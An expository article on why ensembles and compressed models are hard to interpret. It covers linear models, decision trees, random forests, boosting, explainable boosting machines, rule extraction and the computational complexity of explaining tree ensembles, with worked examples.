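# Why ensembles and compressed representations are hard to interpret, and when accuracy costs interpretability

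## What it means to interpret a predictive model

A predictive model is a function that takes measurements of a case (called variables or features), such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and returns a guess at something unknown about that case, such as the risk of death. Training, or fitting, sets the function's adjustable numbers (its parameters) using past cases with known answers. The task is regression when the answer is a quantity and classification when it is a category.

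Some fitted models are short enough to write on an index card. Others combine hundreds of smaller models, or compress the inputs into a few abstract summaries before predicting. These models are often very accurate, but their users often cannot tell why one case scored high and another low. Researchers have argued for decades over whether accuracy requires this loss of understanding, partly because "understanding a model" can mean several things.

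### Prediction and information

People fit models to data to predict responses to future inputs and to learn how nature connects inputs to responses. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, called these goals prediction and information. He pictured nature as a box that takes in inputs and produces responses. A fitted model can match those responses closely and still produce them through a quite different process.

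One of Breiman's consulting projects shows how much the two can differ. In the 1960s ozone became a serious health problem in the Los Angeles Basin, and the chemistry was understood in outline. Car exhaust rose into the lower atmosphere, where a layer of warm air trapped it, and sunlight drove a reaction that produced ozone two to three hours after the morning commute. That account is a specification, meaning a causal or theoretical statement of which quantities produce the outcome and how, made independently of any fitted model.

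In the mid-1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to forecast ozone levels 12 hours ahead. The project team gathered seven years of readings on more than 450 weather variables, some from stations as far away as Oregon and Arizona. They ran large linear regressions, pruned the variables, added squares and products of the remaining ones, and pruned again. The forecasts gave too many false alarms and the project failed. Even a successful model would have been hard to compare with the chemistry, because exhaust was the main source of the ozone but the predictors were all about weather. Traffic varied by only a few percent from one weekday to the next, so it was no help in telling bad days from good ones.

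Most specifications are looser than this. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, describes the usual form in the social sciences, where the theory is that a construct $\mathcal{X}$ causes a construct $\mathcal{Y}$ through some function $\mathcal{F}$, and the statistician fits a function $f$ to measured variables $X$ and $Y$. Constructs are abstractions, such as perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use in the technology acceptance model, a theory of why people take up new software. Researchers first write down hypotheses (ease of use raises perceived usefulness, and both raise the intention to use a website), then decide what to measure. $\mathcal{F}$ is rarely detailed enough to determine a single $f$. Checking a fitted model against a theory therefore means matching both the model's inputs to the theory's quantities and the form of $f$ to the form of $\mathcal{F}$, and either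 match can fail without the other.

Physics has the clearest examples. Newton's law of gravity, $F = G m_1 m_2 / r^2$, both specifies a model and is readable. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, point out that a reader can tell from its form alone that it predicts closed orbits, whatever the value of $G$, and that it shouldn't be used as $r$ approaches zero. They distinguish understanding a model's structure from connecting that structure to existing scientific knowledge. A person can do the first without being able to do the second.

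### Accuracy on cases the model has not seen

Predictive accuracy is about error on new data. Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, give the standard definition: choose a loss $L$ that measures the distance between a prediction and the truth, then average it over $n$ cases that played no part in the fitting,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big).$$

A low average loss means high accuracy. In regression the usual loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual values. In classification it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average is the share of mistakes.

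A predictive model has to be tested on new cases because a look-up table that stores every past case with its answer has zero error on those cases and, as Gambhir and colleagues note, no predictive power for any other. The simplest safeguard is to hold back some data for testing. *Data and Models*, a textbook chapter, uses two thirds of 728 days of bicycle rentals for fitting and one third for testing. A support vector machine (a flexible method with no short formula to read) predicts the next day's rentals more accurately than a linear regression, a single decision tree or a random forest, which pools many trees. With small data sets, the result of one split depends partly on which cases are held back, so Breiman would leave out a random tenth of the cases, fit on the rest, measure the error on the tenth, and average over 100 repetitions.

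### How to read a linear model and a decision tree

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\hat{y} = b_0 + b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2 + \dots + b_p x_p.$$

The weight $b_j$ is the change in the prediction when $x_j$ increases by one unit and the other inputs stay fixed. If a case scored high, the large terms in its sum explain why.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a scoring system that people can use without a calculator. A scoring system is a linear model with few terms and whole-number weights, and this one predicts the risk that someone will be arrested within three years of release. It has five items. For example, two or more prior arrests add a point, release at age 18 to 24 adds a point, and release at 40 or over subtracts one. A short table converts the total into a probability. Someone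 with no prior arrests scores −1 if released at 45 (a risk of 11.9%), 0 at 30 (26.9%), and 1 at 22 (50.0%). The table follows the curve $1/(1+e^{1-s})$, where $s$ is the score, so each extra point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7 for everyone.

A decision tree has no sum. The reader starts at the top, answers a question about the case, takes the matching branch, and repeats until the branches run out. The end point is a leaf, and each leaf holds one prediction, which TensorFlow's *Visualizing and interpreting decision trees* (2023) illustrates with a price for regression and "cancer or not-cancer" for classification. The lecture slides for LMU's *Interpretable Machine Learning* write the tree as a formula,

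$$\hat{f}(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} c_m \, \mathbf{1}\{x \in R_m\},$$

where the questions cut the space of possible inputs into $M$ regions $R_m$, and $c_m$ is the constant prediction for region $m$. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{x \in R_m\}$ equals 1 if the case falls in that region and 0 otherwise, so only one term ever survives.

A rule list is a lopsided tree in which every "no" leads to the next question. Rudin gives an example with three rules, which the CORELS algorithm found in records from Broward County, Florida. It predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, then for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, then for anyone with more than three. Everyone else gets a prediction of no arrest. A 30-year-old with four priors fails both age conditions but meets the last rule, which is the complete reason for the prediction of arrest. Sex plays no part in that prediction,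 although it would determine the prediction for a 19-year-old with no priors. In the scoring system, by contrast, being young adds one point whatever the other variables are. A tree can let the effect of one variable depend on another, so no single number sums up what a variable does.

### Three senses of "interpretable"

Both examples look interpretable, but there is no agreed formal test of interpretability. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) criticizes the field for not settling on a definition, and *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) still lists the formal conditions as an open question. Rudin doubts that an all-purpose definition is possible, since what counts as readable varies with the subject. A workable informal definition is that a model is interpretable if a person can follow the model itself from input to prediction. This doesn't specify how much the person must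 be able to do, and Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) separates three abilities that are often given the same label.

A model is simulatable if a person can use its inputs and parameters to work through every step of a prediction in reasonable time. This depends more on the model's size than on its type, so a linear model with ten thousand terms is not simulatable. A decision tree ten questions deep can have 1,024 leaves, though any one prediction takes at most ten answers. A user could therefore easily check a single prediction without being able to keep the whole tree in mind. Researchers who want simulatable trees usually cap the depth, as *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) does.

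Decomposability means that each part of a model has its own meaning. A node in a tree might stand for "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150", and a weight might represent the strength of an association. The inputs must also be understandable, which rules out models built on anonymous or heavily processed features. Lipton warns that the meaning of a weight can change with the other inputs. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the other inputs include old age, infancy or a weak immune system, presumably because the people most at risk are also the most likely to get the vaccine.

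Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, we can prove that training converges to a unique solution, even on a new dataset. Many tree-fitting programs have no such guarantee because they choose splits one at a time and may miss the best tree. Rudin observes that when such a tree predicts badly, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the search or the limits on the tree.

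*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency as nested, so that any simulatable model also has the other two properties. This doesn't seem to hold for every model. A person can easily work through a five-term linear model by hand when its inputs are unlabelled laboratory scores, but they won't know what any of the weights mean.

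### Explanations that come afterwards

When a model is not interpretable, people often build an account of its predictions after training, called a post-hoc explanation. Lipton lists several kinds, including written justifications, heat maps over an image, similar past cases, and a small linear model fitted to the big model's behaviour around one case. Post-hoc explanation is attractive because it leaves the original model, and therefore its accuracy, unchanged. Lipton adds that human decision-makers are interpretable only in this way, since people may explain a choice by a different process from the one that produced it.

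An explanation of a predictive model may only approximate what the model does. Rudin argues that if the explanation matched the original model everywhere, it would be the original model, and the black box would be unnecessary. If it does not match, it is wrong somewhere, and the user does not know where. An explanation can also match the model's predictions while relying on different variables. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data Rudin discusses, so a second model built to explain the first could mimic its predictions fairly well with a rule about race, which the first model never used.

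The dilemma applies most strongly to explanations meant to replace the whole model. Some explanations are narrower. "With \$1,000 less debt, this application would have succeeded" can be exactly true of a lending model, but it explains only the decision about one applicant.

### A readable model can still be wrong about causes

Neither a readable model nor a good post-hoc explanation is a causal claim. Breiman said of conclusions from fitted models that they "are about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism". This is easy to forget. Breiman once showed a group of Colorado judges a large decision tree for delays in criminal trials. One of its splits was on District N, where cases took longer. On the way out, one judge told another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." But the tree showed only that cases took longer there, which could have been because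 they were harder.

A well-known example comes from a mid-1990s research project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, recounts that one method learned a readable rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of death. A logistic regression, which is a linear model with its sum converted into a probability, learned the same pattern as a negative weight on asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where they were treated so well that they died less often than other patients. Without that care their risk was much higher, so a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have sent home patients who needed intensive care.

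Testing on held-out patients would not have caught this error, because those patients had received the same care and the rule predicted their outcomes well. A person caught it because the rule was readable and they had medical knowledge that the model did not contain.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure varies with age, a good linear model will use age to correct the blood pressure reading, so age gets a non-zero weight despite having no association with the disease. They conclude that even a simple model can't be interpreted unambiguously without knowing how the data arose.

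### The trade-off as a claim

The accuracy-interpretability trade-off is the claim that, past some point, more accurate predictions require a less interpretable model. Grote and Buchholz set two conditions for a real trade-off: no model can be both the most accurate and the easiest to interpret, and the choice must be hard because each option is better in some respect that matters.

Rudin gives a formula in which the exchange is explicit. Among all the rule lists or trees under consideration, choose the one that minimises

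$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{size of the model},$$

where size might be the number of rules. With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule earns its place only if it cuts the training error by at least one percentage point. But a formula that sets a price does not show that anyone has to pay it on new data. Allowing more complicated functions can never raise the lowest error that some function in the collection could achieve. The fitting procedure has to find that function from limited data, however, and a larger collection also gives it more ways to fit noise. So the trade-off is an empirical claim, and the answer may differ from one data set to the next and with the sense of "interpretable" in use. Breiman thought that accuracy and simplicity generally conflict, while Rudin calls the idea of a necessary trade-off a myth.

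## How combining models hides the reasons for a prediction

Breiman's main evidence for a conflict between accuracy and simplicity came from ensembles. An ensemble makes a prediction by averaging, adding or taking a vote among the outputs of several models, called base models. The base models are usually decision trees, and a person may be able to read any one of them easily. It is less obvious why combining them makes predictions hard to explain, since some ensembles of a million trees can be shown on a single page of graphs.

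### Bagging, forests, boosting and stacking

In *The Generalization Paradox of Ensembles*, Elder (2003) divides building an ensemble into two steps, first building varied models and then combining their estimates. The main methods differ mostly in how they make the models vary.

Bagging (short for bootstrap aggregating) fits each tree to a different random sample of the training data. Given $N$ past cases, the program draws $N$ cases at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. With a large data set, a sample contains about 63% of the original cases. The program fits a tree to the sample, then repeats this with new samples. To predict a new case, it averages the trees' predictions (for a quantity) or takes their majority vote (for a category). Breiman, who introduced bagging in 1996, found that it helps when the fitting procedure is unstable, meaning that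 a small change in the data can produce a very different model. Tree fitting is unstable in this sense. When Breiman removed a random 2–3% of the training cases in later experiments, he could get a tree quite unlike the original, with almost the same test error.

A random forest adds a second source of variety. An ordinary tree-fitting program considers every variable at each split. A forest program considers only several, picked at random each time, so one strong variable cannot be the top split in every tree. Breiman suggested growing 50 or 100 trees.

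Boosting builds its models in sequence. Suppose a patient stayed in hospital for 10 days and the average stay is 6. The first prediction is 6 for everyone, which leaves this patient with an error of 4. The program then fits a small tree to all the patients' errors, and this patient might land in a leaf where the average error is 3. The program adds only a fraction of that, say a tenth, so the prediction moves to 6.3 and the remaining error is 3.7. The next tree fits the new errors, and so on for hundreds of rounds. Some older versions instead give badly predicted cases more weight in the next round. Either way, the later trees make little sense alone, because tree 300 models what the first 299 trees got wrong, and doctors have no intuitions about that.

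Stacking combines models of different kinds, such as a tree, a neural network and a linear regression. Another model, often a linear regression, learns how much weight to give each one. In the version Elder describes, the combining model learns from leave-one-out estimates, in which each base model predicts a case after training on all the other cases. Without this precaution, a base model that had memorised its training cases would look perfect and receive nearly all the weight.

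### Average error minus disagreement

For squared error there is an exact account of why averaging helps. Take one case with true answer $y$, let $f_1, \dots, f_M$ be the predictions of $M$ base models, and let $\bar f$ be their average. Krogh and Vedelsby showed in 1994 that

$$(\bar f - y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(f_m - y)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(f_m - \bar f)^2 .$$

The left side is the ensemble's error. The first term on the right is the average error of the base models, and the second is their disagreement, measured as the spread of their predictions around the average prediction.

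The proof starts by writing each model's error as $f_m - y = (\bar f - y) + (f_m - \bar f)$, then squaring it and averaging over the models. The two squared parts give the ensemble's squared error plus the disagreement. The cross term is $2(\bar f - y)$ times the average of $f_m - \bar f$, which is zero because deviations from a mean sum to zero. The average squared error therefore equals the ensemble's squared error plus the disagreement, which rearranges to the identity. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives the same argument for weighted averages.

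Suppose the truth is 10 and three models predict 7, 11 and 15. Their squared errors are 9, 1 and 25, which average 11.67. The ensemble predicts the mean, 11. The three predictions' squared distances from this mean are 16, 0 and 16, which average 10.67. The ensemble's squared error is therefore $11.67 - 10.67 = 1$, which matches $(11 - 10)^2$.

The second model also predicted 11, so it did as well alone as the ensemble did. The identity guarantees only that the ensemble is at least as good as its average member, and a good member may match or beat it. But nobody knows in advance which member that will be. Elder reports a comparison of five algorithms on six data sets in which every algorithm came first or second at least twice. All four ways of combining them compared well with the best single algorithm on each problem.

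Disagreement has no value by itself, either. If the three predictions were 0, 11 and 22, the disagreement would rise to 80.67, but the average error would rise to 81.67 and the ensemble would still be off by 1. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) therefore argues that designers should treat diversity as part of a trade-off rather than maximise it. The paper also objects that people often cite the identity as the reason all ensembles work, when it holds only for squared error and a plain average. With majority voting, disagreement can make things worse. If one classifier is right about a case and two are wrong, their average error is two thirds, but the vote is wrong, so its error is 1. The paper derives similar identities for several other losses and shows that, for votes, the effect of disagreement depends on how the true answers are distributed.

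The identity does apply to yes/no questions if the models give probabilities and the ensemble averages them. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) uses it this way for teams of AI forecasters. A forecaster is hard to replace if the best team without it is much worse. Such a forecaster contributed a large share of its team's disagreement.

How much can averaging gain? *AgenticRS-EnsNAS* (2026), a paper on designing models for use in ensembles, gives a formula for base models that all have the same design. If each one's predictions have variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have correlation $\rho$, the expected error falls by

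$$\sigma^2 \cdot \frac{M-1}{M}\,(1-\rho)$$

compared with a single model. With $\rho = 0.5$, ten models gain $0.45\sigma^2$, and infinitely many would gain only $0.5\sigma^2$. Past the first ten or so, making the models less alike does more good than adding new ones, provided that they don't become much worse individually. Breiman (2000), in *Randomizing Outputs to Increase Prediction Accuracy*, took this quite far. He left the inputs alone and randomly altered the recorded answers before fitting each model, and the resulting ensembles consistently beat bagging.

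### What forests gained over single trees

Breiman's 2001 comparison of random forests with single trees did much to establish the idea that gaining accuracy means losing interpretability. The forest had a lower test error than the single tree on all ten classification data sets. The table starts with the data set where the forest removed the largest share of the single tree's errors.

| Data set | Single tree error (%) | Forest error (%) |
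|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 0.062 | 0.007 |
| Letters | 12.4 | 3.4 |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1 | 6.2 |
| Ionosphere | 11.2 | 5.5 |
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| Satellite | 14.8 | 8.6 |
| DNA | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| Soybean | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| Glass | 30.4 | 22.0 |
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 24.2 |

The size of the gain varies widely. The forest removed almost three quarters of the errors for letters, but only about one in 23 for diabetes. For shuttle, the large ratio reflects a difference of only eight mistakes, with the forest making one instead of nine in 14,500 test cases. On four of the larger data sets, Breiman also compared the forest with 18 classifiers from an earlier project. The forest ranked first on all four, and the next best method had an average rank of 7.3.

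Breiman gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He called tracing how 100 trees produced a vote "a Herculean task". The grades fairly summarize the table, but the table doesn't show how the best readable model would have scored. It compares forests only with single trees, grown by a program that chose splits one at a time.

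### Different reasons behind one number

Under squared error, an ensemble's whole advantage over its average member comes from cases where the members give different predictions, which means they must be following different rules. If all the members gave the same predictions, a person could read one and ignore the rest, but the disagreement term would be zero and combining them would gain nothing.

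Suppose the predictions of 7, 11 and 15 are days in hospital. The first tree predicts 7 because the patient is under 50 and has no chronic illness. The second predicts 11 because of a low oxygen reading, and the third predicts 15 because the patient is on a ventilator. The ensemble averages these and predicts 11. Although the second tree also predicts 11, the oxygen reading alone doesn't explain the ensemble's prediction, because a change in either of the other trees' predictions would have changed the average. A full explanation has to list the paths through all three trees. With 500 trees, it has to list 500 paths, and the list differs from patient to patient.

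Still, disagreement among trees doesn't always make a model harder to read. Three trees might all split on age alone, at 48, 50 and 53. They disagree about a patient of 51, but their average is a simple step function of age that is easy to follow. Elder's plots of bagged trees show this smoothing, with gentler steps than a single tree has. So something else must make a typical forest unreadable.

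### A vote among 21 one-question trees

An ensemble can follow a simple rule even when its members often disagree. Suppose a forest has one tree for each of 21 yes/no risk factors, and each tree predicts "high risk" if its factor is present. The trees disagree about almost every patient, but their majority vote is "high risk" whenever at least 11 of the 21 factors are present.

The same rule can be written as one decision tree, because any ensemble of trees, like a single tree, divides the input space into regions with a constant prediction in each. But Elder points out that the single tree equivalent to a bag of $M$ one-question trees can need up to $2^M$ leaves. For the majority vote, we can count the minimum exactly. If a patient has exactly 11 factors present, the path to their leaf must check all 11, because otherwise someone with only ten could reach the same leaf and get the wrong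 answer. Patients with different sets of 11 therefore need different leaves, and there are $\binom{21}{11} = 352{,}716$ such sets. The same argument applies to patients with exactly 11 factors absent, so the tree needs at least 705,432 leaves. A tree that stops as soon as it has found 11 factors present or 11 absent has exactly that many.

*On the Trade-off between the Number of Nodes and the Number of Trees* (Akutsu, Melkman and Takasu, 2023) studies the general version of this trade-off. Computing the majority of $n$ features is trivial with $n$ trees, while a single tree needs on the order of $2^n/\sqrt{n}$ nodes. As the number of trees falls from $n$, the required tree size rises gradually at first. With $n-2$ trees, for example, trees with on the order of $n^2$ nodes are enough.

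In this example, the ensemble is readable, unlike the single tree, because each factor adds one point to a total regardless of the other factors, and only the total matters. Rudin's scoring system for arrests has the same structure with a few different weights. Even ten thousand weighted one-question trees on the same 21 factors would reduce to 21 point values and a constant, since all the trees that share a factor can be added together.

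Deeper trees cannot be added up this way. A tree with two levels of questions can make the effect of one factor depend on another, and 21 factors form 210 pairs. A tree with six levels can involve six factors at once, and there are 54,264 groups of six. A forest of such trees does not use all of these groups, but finding out what one factor does still requires checking every tree that contains it, along with the other factors on its path. Interactions between factors therefore reduce readability more than the number of models does.

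A combined model may be less flexible than its parts, even when it is hard to interpret. Elder measured flexibility by adding a little random noise to the training answers, refitting the model, and recording how far its fitted values followed the noise. For every split allowed, this measure grew by about 3.67 for single trees and 3.05 for bags of five trees. Averaging cancels much of what each tree picked up by chance. The resulting lower flexibility helps explain why ensembles can have so many parameters without overfitting, but it doesn't make them easier to interpret.

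### An ensemble that collapses into curves

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) makes use of the fact that trees on a single variable can be added together. It is a kind of generalized additive model (GAM), a model that adds up one curve per input variable:

$$g(\text{expected outcome}) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_p(x_p).$$

Here $\beta_0$ is a constant and $g$ is a fixed function that puts the outcome on a suitable scale. It usually leaves a quantity unchanged, and it converts a probability to log-odds. Older GAMs mostly used smooth curves called splines. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released the first EBM software in *InterpretML*. This software builds the curves by boosting small trees.

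*Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) describes the steps. The program first sorts each variable's values into bins. It fits a shallow tree using only the first variable, multiplies the tree's predictions by a small learning rate, and stores the result as the first draft of that variable's curve. It then fits a tree to the remaining errors using only the second variable, and does the same for each variable after that. It repeats this cycle many times. Ordinary boosting would let each tree split on whichever variables reduced the error most, which is how interactions between variables enter the model.

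Suppose one of the trees on age adds −0.2 below 60 and +0.5 above, and a later tree adds −0.1 below 45 and +0.2 above. Together they contribute −0.3 below 45, 0 from 45 to 60, and 0.7 above 60. A single step function with these three values can replace both trees. After thousands of rounds, the combined function has many small steps and looks like a curve.

InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* lists the current default settings: trees with two leaves, up to 1,024 bins per variable, up to 25,000 rounds, and 16 separate models fitted to different subsets of the data and then averaged. With ten variables that allows as many as four million trees, although training normally stops much earlier. The result is still ten curves. Averaging the 16 models does no harm, because the average of sums of curves is another sum of curves, and the spread among the 16 gives each curve an error band.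 (Linear models share this property, so a bagged linear regression is just a linear regression with averaged weights. The average of several trees is generally not a tree of similar size.)

To make a prediction, the program looks up one number on each curve and adds the numbers together. A user can sort them to see which variable contributed most. Nori and colleagues show one prediction that depends mainly on the person's capital gains. In the same example, the age curve climbs steeply from age 20 to 50.

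Purely additive models miss interactions between variables, so EBMs add terms for a few pairs. As Caruana (2020) explains in a tutorial, the program first fits the single-variable curves and freezes them. It then uses a fast approximate method to rank all possible pairs by how well each would account for the remaining errors, and boosts only the top few. Each pair term is a two-way table that a person can view as a heat map. By default, the number of pairs is 0.9 times the number of variables, so a model with ten variables gets nine of the 45 possible pairs. EBMs normally leave out higher-order interactions, which could make them less accurate than an unrestricted ensemble. InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine* describes EBMs as often matching the accuracy of black-box models, a claim best judged on the benchmark comparisons.

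The curves show exactly what the model does, but other curves may fit the data about as well. Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, trained EBMs on bicycle rentals with 92 combinations of settings. Some had coarse curves and one pair term, while others had fine-grained curves and three pair terms. Their accuracy was similar, but a manager looking at the graphs would have seen noticeably different patterns. InterpretML also warns that a change to the default training procedure in February 2024 may alter the learned curves. The curves may not match what experts believe, either. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026), which uses EBMs to control wind farms, notes that domain knowledge may not justify a model's explanations.

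### Turning a forest into one tree

EBMs are built to be readable. Another approach is to train an unrestricted ensemble and then look for a readable model that makes similar predictions. The simplest version is a surrogate tree, a single tree trained on the ensemble's predictions instead of the true answers. It is a post-hoc explanation, and the usual measure of its quality is fidelity, the share of cases on which it agrees with the ensemble.

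In 1996, Breiman and Shang proposed "born-again trees", single trees that imitate an ensemble. According to *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023), they sought the tree that best represents a given prediction function for a given distribution of inputs. Because the ensemble can label any invented case, a program can generate as many training examples as the tree needs. But a tree small enough to read will usually disagree with the ensemble on some inputs.

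An ensemble of decision trees that votes by majority can also be converted exactly into a single tree. In *On Computing Optimal Tree Ensembles*, Komusiewicz, Kunz and colleagues (2023) do this by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on, then labeling each final leaf with the majority vote. If there are $\ell$ trees with at most $s$ splits each, the combined tree has at most $(s+1)^\ell - 1$ splits, so ten trees with seven splits each could need about a billion. Komusiewicz and colleagues prove that exponential growth of this kind is unavoidable for some data sets.

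In practice, a single tree that matches a forest can be much smaller than the worst case. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) presents an algorithm that finds the smallest single tree with exactly the same predictions as the forest for every possible input. For forests of ten trees with about 51 leaves in total, the equivalent single trees had about 227 leaves when the algorithm minimised leaves and about 567 when it minimised depth. In the worst case, a single tree equivalent to a forest of that size could have more than 11 million leaves. The actual numbers are lower partly because the trees in a forest share variables, so many combinations of their branches contradict each other (no patient is both under 40 and over 60), and partly because neighbouring regions often get the same prediction.

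A tree with 227 leaves is still too large for a person to hold in mind, even though it represents a very small forest of ten shallow trees. But many of those leaves cover combinations of inputs that contain no actual cases. When Vidal and colleagues pruned such regions, the 567-leaf trees shrank to about 33 leaves. The pruned tree is no longer guaranteed to match the forest everywhere, and it may differ on unusual cases that the training data did not cover. That may be acceptable to someone who wants to know how the forest treats typical patients, but an auditor looking for strange behaviour on rare patients would lose the information they need.

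### Keeping a few rules

A single tree can't easily represent an ensemble that adds up many small effects, as the 21-vote example shows. Rule extraction avoids this problem by keeping the addition. Every path from the top of a tree to a leaf is a rule ("if the patient is ventilated and has more than eight diagnoses, add 2.9 days"), and the ensemble's prediction is a weighted sum of all its rules. RuleFit, a method from 2008, collects the rules from every tree and fits a linear regression with a penalty that pushes most of their weights to exactly zero. The rules with non-zero weights form the new model.

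Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025), in *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, extend the idea by letting their program shorten rules as well as discard them. Shortening helps because a rule with seven conditions is hard to read and may apply to very few cases. In one example, they predict household income from a US survey with 4,000 respondents and 15,000 variables. They score models by $R^2$ on new data, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. A four-leaf tree scored 0.28. A boosted ensemble of 500 six-level trees scored 0.55 and contained 32,000 rules. Ten rules extracted from the ensemble scored 0.50. Across 25 other data sets, ten-rule models had a median loss in $R^2$ of around 10% relative to the full ensemble.

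Results were better still in their hospital example, which predicted how long intensive-care patients would stay, using 217 variables from 21,023 admissions. A single tree scored 0.21, an ensemble of 1,000 trees scored 0.32, and ten extracted rules scored 0.31. The rules form a scorecard that starts from the average stay and adds or subtracts days. For example, it subtracts 1.82 days if a certain airway pressure stayed at or below 23.35, and adds 1.65 days for patients with a particular pre-existing condition.

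This scorecard is short enough for a doctor to calculate any one patient's prediction by hand, but it still contains interactions. Mechanical ventilation has no single effect on the prediction because it appears in four of the ten rules, each time combined with other conditions. Those four rules can add from 0 to 9.98 days, depending on the patient's diagnoses, breathing rate, care unit and ventilator settings.

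Liu and colleagues also compared their rule sets with surrogate trees and other readable tree-based models of the same size, from 5 to 30 rules. The extracted rules consistently predicted better, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the greater flexibility of rule sets. The 21-vote example is consistent with this explanation, because a sum of 21 short rules can express something that would take a single tree hundreds of thousands of leaves.

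However, a good score for extracted rules does not show that they match the ensemble's predictions. The extraction program chooses and weights the rules to fit the true outcomes, without checking them against the ensemble. The ten-rule hospital model and the 1,000-tree ensemble have almost the same $R^2$, but they could give very different predictions for a particular patient, so the ten rules may not explain a prediction the hospital got from the ensemble. If the hospital can use the ten rules instead, it no longer needs to explain the ensemble, and $R^2$ is 0.01 lower.

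## How hard it is to compute an explanation of an ensemble

A hospital that keeps its ensemble instead of replacing it with ten extracted rules may still have to explain one of the ensemble's predictions. A program could do this without anyone reading 500 paths, by searching the trees for an exact answer to a narrow question, such as which of the patient's measurements were enough to determine the vote. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) work out how long such searches can take for ensembles of decision trees, linear models and neural networks. They use a notion from earlier work by Barceló and colleagues called computational interpretability, which counts a model as interpretable if a program can efficiently generate explanations of its predictions, whether or not a person would understand them.

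### Five questions about one prediction

*On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2021) gives an example small enough to check by hand, in which three trees vote on whether a patient has heart disease.

- Tree 1 votes yes if the patient has blocked arteries and chest pain.
- Tree 2 votes yes if the patient has poor circulation and weighs over 75.
- Tree 3 starts with circulation. If it is good, the tree votes yes for blocked arteries. If it is poor, the tree votes yes for chest pain.

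The patient has blocked arteries, poor circulation, chest pain and a weight of 70. Trees 1 and 3 vote yes and tree 2 votes no, so the forest predicts heart disease. Going through all the combinations shows that the forest predicts yes for patients with chest pain who also have either blocked arteries, or both poor circulation and a weight over 75.

Bassan and colleagues study five questions that someone might ask about such a prediction. The first is whether a given set of features is a *sufficient reason*, meaning that these features settle the prediction whatever values the others take. If $f$ is the ensemble, $x$ is the patient, and $(x_S; z_{\bar S})$ is a case with the patient's values for the features in $S$ and arbitrary values $z$ for the rest, then $S$ is sufficient when

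$$f(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } z.$$

Blocked arteries and chest pain together pass this test. The next question is whether any sufficient reason has at most $d$ features. In this example, the smallest sufficient reason has two features, because no single feature is enough.

One can also ask for the smallest change that flips the prediction. A *contrastive reason* is a set of features whose values can be changed to flip it. For this patient, changing one feature is enough, because the forest would predict "no" without the blocked arteries.

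Counting completions is a less strict version of the sufficiency test. It measures the share of all the ways to fill in the other features that leave the prediction unchanged. If we hold only "blocked arteries" fixed and treat weight as either over 75 or not, the share is half, because the prediction then depends entirely on chest pain.

The last question asks for a feature's Shapley value, its average contribution to the prediction over all orders in which features can be revealed:

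$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big).$$

Here $n$ is the number of features and $v(S)$ is the expected prediction when we know only the features in $S$. Bassan and colleagues assume that the features are independent. Suppose each of the four features is equally likely to take either of its two values, and count a prediction of yes as 1 and no as 0. The forest's expected output is then 0.31, and its output for this patient is 1. The Shapley values divide the difference of 0.69 among the features: chest pain gets 0.40, blocked arteries 0.32, poor circulation 0.03 and weight −0.06.

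### What the complexity classes mean

Four yes/no features give only 16 possible patients, so a program can try them all, but 50 features give about $10^{15}$. Complexity theory sorts problems by how quickly the work for the hardest inputs of each length grows as the inputs get longer.

A problem is in P if some program always solves it in a number of steps that is at most a fixed power of the input's length. It is in NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a program can check quickly, and in coNP if every "no" answer does. The smallest-change question is in NP because, if two changes are enough, the altered patient is the evidence, and running the forest once checks it. The question of whether a set of features is sufficient is in coNP because a single counterexample patient proves that the set is not sufficient, but there may be no short proof that a set is sufficient.

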